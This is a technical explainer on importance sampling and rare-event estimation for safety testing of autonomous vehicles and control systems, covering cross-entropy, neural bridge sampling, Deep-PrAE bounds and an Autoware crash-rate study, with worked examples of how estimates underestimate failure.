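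To represent differences between drivers, the researchers trained several of these models and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 404 weights in the network's last layer. Each simulation draws a new set of weights and uses it for all five human drivers. In some simulations they therefore all drive aggressively at once, which is probably less common in real traffic. The researchers chose the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds themselves, with speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second, so the base distribution comes partly from data and partly from assumptions.

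### What counted as dangerous

O'Kelly and colleagues scored each simulation run by its minimum *time to collision*. Time to collision is the distance to another car divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. They estimated the probability that this minimum falls below a threshold γ.

The probability that the minimum time to collision falls below γ differs from the crash probability. The simulator measures distance from the centre of the tested car to the edge of the other one, so the time to collision is still above zero when the two bodies touch and the run ends. If a car 4.8 metres long runs into the back of another, the measured distance at contact is 2.4 metres. With γ at 0.14 seconds, the crash counts only if the closing speed is at least 2.4/0.14, or 17 metres per second (about 60 kilometres an hour). Sideswipes, which were frequent among the most dangerous runs, reach low times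 to collision more easily because the centre of a car is closer to its sides than to its ends. The example videos include a crash with a minimum of 0.56 seconds and a near miss with a minimum of 0.23. The true crash probability was therefore probably higher than the estimates for the lowest thresholds.

### The cross-entropy method

The ideal proposal q* is the base distribution restricted to dangerous runs. With the *cross-entropy method*, the tester picks a family of distributions q_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, and looks for the member closest to q*. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

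∫ q*(x) ln[q*(x)/q_θ(x)] dx.

Only the part −∫ q*(x) ln q_θ(x) dx depends on θ. This part is the cross-entropy, which gives the method its name. Nobody can compute it directly, because q* is unknown, so the tester approaches it in rounds:

1. Draw disturbances from the current proposal and simulate them.
2. Keep the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 1%. Once that share all lies beyond the real threshold, keep every run beyond the threshold instead.
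3. Give each kept run its importance weight wᵢ relative to the current proposal.
4. Choose the θ that maximises Σ wᵢ ln q_θ(xᵢ) over the kept runs.
5. Repeat with the new proposal.

For a normal proposal with a fixed standard deviation, step 4 reduces to a weighted mean of the kept runs:

new centre = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

In the earlier cut-in example, the average sensor error X has a standard normal distribution and the car crashes when X is above 4. After a few rounds have moved the proposal's centre from 0 to 2, the weight of a run is e^(2 − 2X). The tester then simulates ten cut-ins and keeps the worst three.

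| X | Closest distance | Weight | Weight × X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 21 cm | 0.0334 | 0.0901 |
| 3.0 | 16 cm | 0.0183 | 0.0549 |
| 3.5 | 8 cm | 0.0067 | 0.0236 |
| Sum | | 0.0584 | 0.1686 |

The new centre is 0.1686/0.0584 = 2.89, although no car has crashed yet. An unweighted mean would be 3.07, but the weights lower it because smaller errors are more common in ordinary use. With enough runs per round, the next two rounds move the centre to about 3.7 and then 4.2. It stays there, and 59% of runs end in a crash.

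O'Kelly and colleagues ran 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations on the lidar-only system, kept the worst 1% from each round, and moved the proposal distribution only 80% of the way to each new fit. They used Beta distributions for the starting conditions and a normal distribution for the drivers' network weights. Under the resulting proposal, other cars boxed in the tested car, the cars behind it drove 20% faster, and there were more lane changes and hard braking.

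### A gain that depends on rarity

The researchers then drew 100,000 runs from the learned proposal and compared the estimates with those from crude Monte Carlo. The table gives dangerous runs per million for the lidar-only system, with standard errors. The last column is calculated from the two standard errors for 100,000 runs.

| Threshold | Crude, 1.3 million runs | Crude, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Reduction in variance |
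|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 2.5 times |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 | 4.4 times |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1.5 times |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 | none |

Cross-entropy sampling was clearly more precise than crude sampling for events rarer than about one in 10,000, but no better for events near one in 500. The paper's headline gain of 2 to 20 times is the increase in dangerous runs when using the learned proposal instead of crude sampling. The largest increase, 18 times, was for the camera-based system. Even a 20-fold increase would raise an event's probability from one in 80,000 to only one in 4,000, so nearly every run was still uneventful.

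These comparisons leave out the 500,000 simulations that trained the proposal. If the researchers had used all 600,000 simulations for crude sampling, the standard error at the 0.14-second threshold would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. Because the camera-based system was slower to simulate and their computing budget was limited, the researchers trained on only 20,000 runs, then used 50,000 for the estimate.

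The cross-entropy estimates may also be too low. For the camera-based system, they were below the crude estimates at all four thresholds. At 0.24 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate was 190 ± 31 per million and the crude estimate was 432 ± 90 per million, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The lidar-only system has a gap of the same size at 0.19 seconds. These comparisons are not independent, because the thresholds share the same runs, but under-coverage would produce this pattern. O'Kelly and colleagues describe the cross-entropy estimates for the camera-based system as better calibrated than the crude ones, but they had no long crude run of that system to check against.

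### Too many dimensions and more than one way to fail

The proposal distribution stayed so close to ordinary traffic partly because the researchers let the mean of each of the 404 network weights move by at most 0.01. They set this limit to keep the driving realistic and the importance weights numerically stable.

Stability was a problem because the method refits the proposal to only 50 kept runs in each round. Even if a network weight has no effect on danger, its average over 50 runs differs from its true mean by about 1/√50, or 0.14, standard deviations. A needless shift of δ standard deviations multiplies the mean square of the importance weights by e^(δ²). Over 404 dimensions, chance alone therefore multiplies it by about e^(404/50), or 3,200, which would wipe out any gain from sampling dangerous runs more often.

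One remedy is to search fewer variables. In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) described a cut-in using the other car's speed and distance, and searched over eight driving styles, such as cutting in fast and close. An engineer can understand such a proposal directly, but it covers only the behaviour that the chosen styles can produce.

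A simple proposal can also miss failures when a system can fail in several ways. If the cut-in car crashed when X was above 4 or below −4, the failure probability would double to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. A single normal proposal would usually drift to one side, and with a mean of 4 it would produce a value below −4 about once in 10¹⁵ runs. The estimate would then be half the true value, even though its standard error would be small and its effective sample size large.

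### Neural bridge sampling

Four of the five researchers returned to the problem two years later. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, gave up fitting one simple proposal and instead moved a population of disturbances towards failure in stages, as multilevel splitting does. In place of hard thresholds, they used *tilted* distributions. If f(x) is the safety score of a run and failure means f(x) ≤ γ, the density at level k is proportional to

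b_k(x) = b(x) e^(−β_k max(f(x) − γ, 0)).

At level 0, β is zero and the tilted distribution equals the base distribution. As β grows, the tilted distribution approaches the base distribution restricted to failures. In the cut-in, with β at 5 per metre, the tilt leaves the density of a crash unchanged. It multiplies the density of a run by 0.67 if the smallest gap is 8 centimetres, and by 0.04 if the smallest gap is 63 centimetres. Safe runs become less likely but remain possible, so a sampler can use the slope of f to move from them towards failures.

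At each level, the algorithm goes through these steps with a population of 1,000:

1. It raises β until the average ratio of the new density to the old one falls to 0.3.
2. It resamples the population in proportion to that ratio, which duplicates dangerous disturbances and drops many safe ones.
3. It moves each disturbance eight times by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the disturbance like a ball that gets a random push and then rolls. The gradient of the base density pulls it towards ordinary conditions, and the gradient of f pulls it towards failure. An acceptance rule keeps the tilted distribution unchanged.
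4. It trains a *normalizing flow*, an invertible neural network, to turn the population into a standard normal distribution.

Step 4, the "neural" part, uses the flow to warp the space into a rounder shape, and the next level's moves take place there. This helps because failure regions can be thin or curved, and long moves that start inside them usually end outside.

The remaining task is to link the levels. Let Z_k be the integral of b_k, so that Z₀ = 1. The ratio between successive levels is

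Z_k/Z_{k−1} = (average of √(b_k/b_{k−1}) over level k − 1) / (average of √(b_{k−1}/b_k) over level k).

This works because both averages contain the same integral, ∫ √(b_{k−1}b_k) dx, divided by Z_{k−1} at level k − 1 and by Z_k at level k. Dividing the first average by the second cancels the integral and leaves Z_k/Z_{k−1}. The function √(b_{k−1}b_k) lies between the two levels and is the "bridge" in the method's name. Multiplying all the ratios by the share of the last population that fails gives the failure probability. The estimate varies less when neighbouring levels overlap more. Warping also increases this overlap, because it makes every level look roughly like the same normal distribution.

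### Six experiments

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on six problems, none of them highway traffic:

- In a synthetic problem with two normal variables, failure occurs in two separate corners.
- In MountainCar, a neural network drives a car out of a valley. Other researchers had proved that it always scores at least 90 from a range of positions when the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof does not cover.
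- Two rocket designs try to land within 15 metres of a target in gusty wind, described by 100 random variables. The first has stronger correction thrusters.
- Two neural-network drivers race on random tracks described by 24 variables. Failure means a score of 150 or less, when both average about 900.

For each problem, all methods had the same budget, which ranged from 71,000 to 111,000 simulations across problems. The table gives the root-mean-square relative error over ten trials. The "expected" column gives 1/√(pn), the predicted relative error for crude Monte Carlo.

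| Problem | Failure probability | Crude, expected | Crude, measured | Multilevel splitting | Bridge, no warping | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 158% | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 79% | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 69% | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 24% | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racer 1 (AttentionAgent) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 66% | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
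| Racer 2 (WorldModel) | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 102% | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling had the lowest error on all six, but ten trials give only a rough estimate of the error. Crude sampling was lucky on MountainCar, where its measured error was 49%, well below the expected 79%. The paper reports that multilevel splitting and the unwarped bridge did worse than crude sampling there, but neither method's error was above the expected 79%.

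The reduction in variance, compared with the expected error of crude sampling, ranged from about 500-fold on the synthetic problem to nearly 50-fold for the first rocket and only twofold for the first racer. The racing simulator provides no gradients, so the researchers estimated them from a surrogate model, a Gaussian process fitted to earlier runs. Each race took up to a minute, and the reference probabilities come from only 2 million crude runs. The second racer failed in about 19 of these, so its reference probability has an error of about 23%.

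The racers still show why an average is a poor guide to rare failures. Their mean scores were 903 and 899, but the one with the higher mean failed more than twice as often. A single run of neural bridge sampling would not reliably detect this difference in failure rate, because its errors of 48% and 35% are too large, but averaging the estimates from ten runs would.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

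Sinha and colleagues prove that the squared relative error is at most about 2KD/N, where K is the number of levels, N is the population size, and D depends on how much neighbouring levels overlap. Each level raises the failure probability by a factor of about 1/0.3, so K grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the crash probability being estimated. For a fixed accuracy, the number of simulations grows with (ln p)², whereas the number for crude Monte Carlo grows with 1/p.

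The proof assumes a very large population and Markov chains run long enough that each level's samples are independent draws from the right distribution. It also assumes that the algorithm stops only when at least a third of the population fails. With warping, it further assumes that training finds the best possible fit for the flow, which the researchers concede is hard to ensure for deep networks.

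The experiments allow a check on these assumptions. Without warping, the rule for choosing β keeps D at or below 1/0.3. MountainCar took ten levels, so the bound on the squared error is 2 × 10 × 3.3/1,000, or about 0.07. The unwarped bridge's squared error was 0.39 on MountainCar, and 0.90 and 0.78 on the two racers, where the bounds are similar. At least one assumption must have failed by a wide margin. The likely cause is poor mixing of the chains, which is how the researchers explain the MountainCar result. They note that a tester can estimate the error bound from a single application of the method, but that calculation uses only the places the chains have visited, so it can't account for a failure region they never reached.

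### Proposals that respond to the situation

Both methods treat a run as one long list of numbers. But in a control problem, the disturbance needed to cause a failure depends on the system's current state. To make a pendulum fall over, for example, the disturbance must push it in the direction it already leans.

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, trained neural networks to choose a distribution for the next disturbance from the current state of the simulation. The importance weight of a run is then a product over its steps,

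w = ∏ b(aₜ | sₜ)/q(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the disturbance and sₜ the state at step t. If the disturbances are the only source of randomness, the ideal proposal has a simple form:

q*(a | s) = b(a | s) × P(failure | s, a) / P(failure | s).

The proposal makes a disturbance more likely in proportion to how much the disturbance raises the probability of eventual failure. One of the two algorithms learns these failure probabilities and derives the proposal from them. The other doesn't learn them, and instead uses policy gradients to raise the probability of the disturbances that occurred in failing runs, weighted by w. This second algorithm is the cross-entropy update with a neural network in place of a simple distribution.

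Both algorithms can train two or four proposals together to cover several failure regions. Each run is assigned to the proposal that gives it the highest density, and each proposal is trained only on the runs assigned to it. A run's weight is its base density divided by its average density under all the proposals, so a run that one proposal rarely produces does not get a huge weight if another produces it often.

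The test used a pendulum that receives random pushes over 20 steps and falls with a probability of 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. With 50,000 runs and one proposal, the policy-gradient estimates were 51% too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points between trials. The estimates were consistently low because the proposal had found only one direction of fall. With two proposals, each learned one direction, and the average error shrank to 4%. The other algorithm improved less, probably because neither of its proposals specialized in one direction. Adding the base distribution as a further proposal did not help, since it hardly ever produced a failure. Both algorithms failed in early trials with many disturbances per step.

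### What later work changed

In 2024, Delecki and colleagues tested the policy-gradient method on longer problems and found that it often missed most of the failure probability. They compared it with the cross-entropy method and their own algorithm, SPAIS, using 50,000 runs per trial. The table shows the average error over ten trials, where a minus sign means the estimate was too low.

| Problem | Steps | True probability | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | SPAIS |
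|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −54% | −41% | −4% |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 100 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | −22% | −26% | −2% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | −18% | −91% | −5% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | +63% | −91% | +6% |

The F-16 problem has six disturbances at each of 200 steps, so a weight is a product of 1,200 ratios. A few runs then have nearly all the weight, and the policy-gradient method learns almost entirely from them. SPAIS instead maintains a set of runs and fits the proposal to them, weighting each equally. A new run replaces an old one with a probability that depends on the ratio of their weights. SPAIS also uses a smooth score instead of a yes-or-no test for failure, so the set can move towards failures before it contains any.

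SPAIS uses only one normal distribution per step, but it covers both ways the pendulum can fall because the distribution changes with the pendulum's angle. This works when random events early in the run determine which way the system will fail. Delecki and colleagues argue that Markov chain methods, including neural bridge sampling, generally work only with few dimensions unless the system is differentiable, but they did not test neural bridge sampling on their four problems.

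The cross-entropy method is still in use. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies it to rare errors of language models, while *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses other learned proposals for rare language-model outputs. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) combines an improved cross-entropy method with a surrogate model and refines the surrogate where the proposal concentrates.

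Normalizing flows have since been used as proposals themselves. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) trains several flows at once, with a penalty that keeps them apart so that they do not all converge on the same failure region. The method needs no gradients from the simulator. Helal and Elvira tested it on mathematical benchmarks, including one with four separate failure regions and a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. On the latter, the relative error with two components was 51% at 50 runs per round and 38% at 1,000. With four components, it was about 3% even at 50 runs. The number of components mattered far more than the number of simulations. Helal and Elvira note that choosing the number of components is straightforward when the number of failure regions is known, but for a driving system it is usually unknown.

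## Estimates that miss part of the failure region

In the example of the cut-in car that could crash at either extreme, a proposal that reaches only one failure region can halve the estimate while its standard error stays small. The error is much larger when the proposal misses the region that holds most of the failure probability.

Suppose a system has a single disturbance X that follows a standard normal distribution, and it fails when X is above 4 or below −3. Its failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ plus 1.35 × 10⁻³, or about 1.38 × 10⁻³. A tester who has found only the failures above 4 centres a normal proposal at 4, as in the cut-in example, and draws 10,000 runs. About half the runs fail, and the weighted estimate is close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an apparent relative error of 2.1%, although the true probability is about 44 times as large.

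Under this proposal, a value below −3 is at least seven standard deviations from the centre and occurs once in 780 billion runs. About one experiment in 78 million would include such a run. Its weight, e^(8 − 4X), would be at least 485 million, and dividing by 10,000 would give an estimated "probability" of at least 48,500. These rare estimates bring the average over all possible experiments up to the correct value, so the estimator is still unbiased. This doesn't help the tester, because practically every real experiment returns 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

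### Why the usual checks give no warning

The sample variance and the effective sample size depend only on the runs the tester has drawn. A system that fails only above 4 would have produced the same 10,000 runs, with the same outcomes and weights, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two systems. The effective sample size over the failing runs is about 1,800, which looks adequate.

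The true variance differs greatly between the two systems. If failures occur only above 4, the mean square of the failure weights is 5.5 times the squared failure probability. With both failure regions, it is 3.9 trillion times, and almost all of that comes from runs the tester will never see. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result for a system that fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. The true ratio of the mean square to the squared failure probability grows exponentially with γ, but unless the number of runs also grows exponentially, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone. A longer version, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), shows that the ratio measured from the sample grows only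 in proportion to γ.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, find the same pattern in events that depend on a sum of many random steps. With a poor proposal and too few runs, the runs either produce no failures or give an estimate of the probability of a smaller event inside the failure event. Waiting until the estimated variance is small does not help, because Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this stopping rule will very probably be met by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, not on the system or the proposal.

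The required sample size is about e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the one in use. Here D is about 27, so about 500 billion runs are needed. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition. The estimate converges on the true value if and only if, for nearly all failures drawn from the base distribution, the ratio of the importance weight to np tends to zero, where n is the number of runs and p is the failure probability. With 10,000 runs, this ratio is 0.00002 for a failure at 4 and 35 million for one at −3.

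The condition leads to a check that does not depend on the proposal's own runs. A tester who has a few failures from another source, such as crude Monte Carlo or accident reports, can compute the weight each would have under the proposal. In the example, 10,000 crude runs would contain about 14 failures, nearly all below −3 and with weights above 485 million. Those runs would also estimate the failure probability to within about 27%, far better than the importance sampling did. But the check works here only because failures in the missed region are fairly common. If both regions were a thousand times rarer, 10,000 crude runs would probably contain no failures.

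### When a missed region is harmless

In the reverse example, the system fails above 3 or below −4, and the tester centres the proposal at 3. The estimate is 1.35 × 10⁻³, only 2.3% too low. The proposal's true variance is still so large that, by the usual formula, a relative error of 10% would take 67 billion runs. In practice, 10,000 runs give an answer within a few per cent of the true value.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue from cases like this that variance is too strict a criterion. They prove that covering the most significant region is enough if the others become exponentially rarer than it and the number of runs stays moderate. This matters in high dimensions, where finding every region can take too much computation. They also warn that leaving regions out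 risks underestimation, and say it is safer to cover them all where feasible. In a black-box test, a tester cannot tell from the runs alone whether the missed region holds 2% of the failure probability or 98%.

### How far the estimates fell short

Arief, Huang and colleagues tested whether standard methods miss part of the failure region when they have to find the failures themselves. One test problem had two normal variables and two separate places where failures were most likely. The researchers knew the shape of the failure region, so they could compute an accurate reference value for the failure probability, which was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ at one setting.

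The cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal found only one of the two failure regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though their apparent error was below 5% in most settings. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. It has no importance weights that could cause errors, but its Markov chains move in small steps, so a population that has drifted towards one region may never reach the other. Cross-entropy with a mixture of two normals performed well.

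Adding components does not always solve the problem. In the longer paper, Arief and colleagues used five normal variables and defined failure as any point outside a sphere, which had a probability of around one in 100 million. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point on the sphere. Cross-entropy estimates with 25, 50 and 75 components were all too low, although more components narrowed the gap. Yet with more than 20,000 samples, their apparent errors were already small.

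The driving test used the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from the earlier stress tests, rather than a learned system. A human-driven car ahead changed its throttle at random every four seconds for a minute, which gives 15 normal variables. Cross-entropy with one normal proposal and multilevel splitting both gave stable estimates, but these were lower than the estimates from a 64-component mixture and from a version of the researchers' own method. The researchers conclude that the two lower estimates were too low. They are probably right, because missing part of the failure region lowers an estimate, but the higher estimates could also be too low. Crude Monte Carlo produced no crashes to compare with, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

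### Turning safe runs into an upper bound

The researchers' remedy, Deep-PrAE, gives up on estimating the failure probability itself and estimates an upper bound. It assumes that the failure region is *orthogonally monotone*: if a disturbance causes a failure, so does any disturbance that is at least as large in every coordinate. Equivalently, if a disturbance is safe, every milder one is safe too. The procedure has five steps:

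1. Run simulations, preferably many of them near the boundary between safe and failing disturbances. Any search method can supply these, including a cross-entropy search that has missed a region.
2. For each safe run, mark as safe every disturbance that is no larger in any coordinate. In two dimensions, this is a rectangle with the origin and the safe run at opposite corners. Treat everything outside these boxes as a possible failure.
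3. Train a neural-network classifier on the runs, then lower its threshold until the region it labels safe lies entirely inside the boxes. The region it labels as failing then contains every real failure, which makes it an *outer approximation*.
4. Find the most likely point in this learned region. For a standard normal base distribution, draw a plane through that point at right angles to the line from the origin, and set aside everything beyond the plane. Find the most likely point in what remains, and continue until nothing is left. These are the *dominating points*.
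5. Build a proposal from equal shares of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point. Draw samples from it, and add up the weights of those that the classifier labels as failures. Dividing by the number of samples gives the estimated upper bound.

Step 3 uses a classifier because the outer approximation given by the boxes has a jagged edge with many corners, and each corner can become a dominating point. In the car-following test, the boxes alone led to 5,644 dominating points, compared with 42 for the classifier at the same setting.

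The dominating points limit the weights. If a is the dominating point that covers a failure and there are k dominating points, the weight of that failure is at most k e^(−|a|²/2). The system that fails above 4 or below −3 has dominating points at −3 and 4, so a failure below −3 now has a weight of at most 2e⁻⁴·⁵, or 0.022, instead of at least 485 million. With the exact failure region, 10,000 runs from this mixture estimate the true probability with a relative error of 2.7%.

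Step 5 never runs the system under test, so drawing more samples there only makes the bound for the learned region more precise. All the evidence about the system comes from the simulations in step 1 and the assumption about the shape of the failure region.

### What the certificate promises

Arief, Huang and colleagues say that an estimator has an *efficiency certificate* if, for a chosen error ε and risk δ,

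P(|estimate − p| > εp) ≤ δ,

with a number of runs that grows no faster than a power of ln(1/p). Crude Monte Carlo fails this test because its number of runs grows with 1/p. The *relaxed* certificate for an upper bound only requires that

P(estimate < (1 − ε)p) ≤ δ.

For example, with ε at 10% and δ at 5%, at most one experiment in 20 gives an estimate that is more than 10% too low, but an estimate can be too high by any amount.

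A program that always returned 1 would satisfy the relaxed condition without running a simulation, so the certificate protects against underestimation but does not guarantee a useful bound. How useful the bound is depends on how closely the classifier follows the real boundary. The certificate also describes only how the number of runs grows as failures become rarer, so a tester cannot use it to determine whether 10,000 runs are enough for a particular car.

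In the tests, the bounds were valid and sometimes fairly tight. For a ten-step random walk, they were at most 2.5 times the true probability. A follow-up paper, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022), reports looser bounds. In a scenario where one car cut in front of the tested car and another followed close behind it, the crash probability was about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the upper bound was 5.3 times too high. Collecting the first-stage runs in batches, each guided by the previous one, removed about half of the excess but doubled the computing time. For a neural network that classifies traffic signs, the bound was 14.3 times the paper's reference value. The paper reports that the excess grows very fast with the number of dimensions, because the first-stage runs can't cover enough of the boundary.

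They also tried a version without the outer approximation. It uses the classifier only to build the proposal, then runs the real system on every sample. Its estimates were within 2% of the reference values, but it has no certificate. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reference values were meant to come from a million crude runs, which would contain about 20 crashes in the driving test and only two errors by the sign classifier. For the signs, they also stopped after finding 100 dominating points, which took 72 hours, although they knew there were far more. Missing the others could cause the underestimation they had warned about in earlier work.

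### Safe runs that prove too much

The certificate depends on the assumption about shape. In the car-following test, the assumption is that harder braking by the lead car would never prevent a crash. The researchers checked this by plotting two variables at a time and holding the other 13 fixed. The crashes were monotone in every plot, but the plots covered pairs from only five of the 15 variables, at most 10 of the 105 possible pairs. A violation could involve the other variables, or three variables at once. For instance, hard braking early also slows the car behind, which might make a later hard stop less dangerous.

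Other systems in the earlier cases break the assumption. The transmission model breaks its first-gear rule at particular throttle settings, and pressing the throttle harder does not always bring it closer to a violation. The cut-in car with a bug crashes only when X is between 4 and 4.01. One safe run at X = 5 would lead Deep-PrAE to mark everything from 0 to 5 as safe, including the interval where the car crashes, and its upper bound could then be below the true failure probability. There is also no reason to expect noise on the pixels of a traffic sign to be monotone.

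If failures occur on both sides of the origin, the boxes have to cover each combination of positive and negative values separately, even if the monotonicity assumption holds on each side. With 15 variables, there are 32,768 combinations. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that systems that violate the assumption get no guarantee, and suggest training a mapping to a space in which the failures are monotone. A guarantee would still require showing that the mapping had worked.

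### Weights that multiply over a long run

An estimate can be too low even when the proposal reaches every failure region, because small differences in the per-step ratios multiply into extreme importance weights over a run with many steps.

Suppose a tester shifts the disturbance by 0.3 standard deviations at each of 200 steps, and the shift has no effect on failures. Each step multiplies the run's weight by the likelihood ratio e^(0.045 − 0.3x), where x is the disturbance in standard deviations. This ratio is typically 0.956, so a typical run ends with a weight of e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001. Yet the average weight over all possible runs must be 1. Half of that average comes from runs with weights above 8,100, which occur about once in 90,000 runs. An experiment with 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing none of these, and the estimates from experiments that contain none average half the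 true failure probability.

For a simulation twice as long, the runs that supply half the average make up only one in a billion runs. Choi and Glynn show that the required number of runs grows roughly as e^(TD), where T is the number of steps and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step. This growth can explain why the policy-gradient method fell so far short on the F-16.

Heavy-tailed weights are easier to notice than a missed region, because a few runs usually dominate the total and the effective sample size is small. The estimated error is still smaller than the true error. When weights are non-negative, the standard error computed from a sample cannot exceed the estimate, so the apparent relative error is at most 100%. In the 200-step example, the true relative error is at least 8,100%.

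### A heavy-tailed search

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, give the proposal heavy tails, which makes extreme disturbances more common and the weights less extreme. Their version of the cross-entropy method draws the whole first round from a heavy-tailed distribution to look for distant failures, then gradually shifts to a light-tailed mixture over later rounds. The mixture starts with 20 components and the method removes redundant ones, so the tester does not have to guess the number of failure regions.

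On a problem with three failure regions, one of them easy to miss, the new method's average estimate over 50 repetitions was 8% off at the hardest setting. The standard method's was 24% off with three components and 31% off with six. With three components, the standard method's results varied by only 7% between repetitions, compared with 15% for the new method. A tester who saw such similar answers from the standard method would have had little reason to suspect that it was missing a region.

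Gao and Karniadakis support this method with numerical evidence only and do not bound its error for a fixed number of runs. The heavy-tailed part helps the method find failure regions, but it has almost disappeared by the last round, so it no longer limits the weights in the final estimate. A region that the early rounds miss can still be missing from that estimate.

### A guarantee for a fixed number of runs

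*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, from April 2026, does give such a bound. The tester draws each run from a distribution aimed at failures with probability α and otherwise from the base distribution, which caps the weights at W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where N is the number of runs and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, counting safe runs as zero. This is an *empirical Bernstein bound*, which uses the measured variance but adds a last term in case the sample has missed something.

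The guarantee requires independent runs and a proposal that the tester fixes before drawing them. The tester must also be able to calculate both densities, which rules out a generator that produces disturbances without giving their probabilities. The guarantee holds for any number of failure regions of any shape.

Suppose the tester draws 10,000 runs for the system that fails above 4 or below −3, and each run has an even chance of coming from the proposal centred at 4 or from the base distribution. The runs from the base distribution will include about seven failures below −3 on average, and the chance that they include none is only 1 in 850. Even with none, the 95% upper limit would be about 0.0018, above the true failure probability of 0.0014, because its last term alone contributes 0.0017.

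That term also makes the guarantee less useful for very rare failures. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6W/N, and W is always greater than 1, so the upper limit on the failure probability can never be as low as the 3/n that crude Monte Carlo gives when no failures are seen. With an even mixture, showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take at least 17 million runs, compared with 3 million crude Monte Carlo runs with no failures. Some extra runs are unavoidable without further assumptions, because only the runs from the base distribution can be relied on to reach an unknown failure region.

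The method does better when failures are common enough to measure. In a test with a simulated quadrotor, the true failure probability was about 0.0137. After a million runs, the method's upper limit was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from crude sampling at the same confidence level. The other test, of adaptive cruise control, had a failure probability of 0.00845. Both probabilities are thousands of times higher than those for which testers most need importance sampling.

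## Measuring Autoware's crash rate in simulated traffic

A car crossing a town meets dozens of other vehicles, each of which can do something different every second, and importance weights taken over so many choices soon become extreme. Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan limit this problem by changing the behaviour of only one nearby vehicle at a time, and only when a crash is possible. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system meant to drive without human supervision under set conditions. Their October 2026 paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, estimates 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles, which is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

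The procedure is called the *Driving Intelligence Test*. Autoware drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six intersections with traffic lights, three roundabouts and a 1,000-foot main road. Each lap has different traffic and ends when the car completes it or crashes. The speed limit is 30 miles an hour, and the weather is always good.

### Simulated drivers who stop paying attention

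The base distribution is ordinary traffic, which the researchers call the *naturalistic driving environment*. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they build it, and the first version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), adds some details. The simulated cars follow one another according to the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula tested in earlier cases, with settings fitted to recordings of American drivers. A second formula determines when they change lanes.

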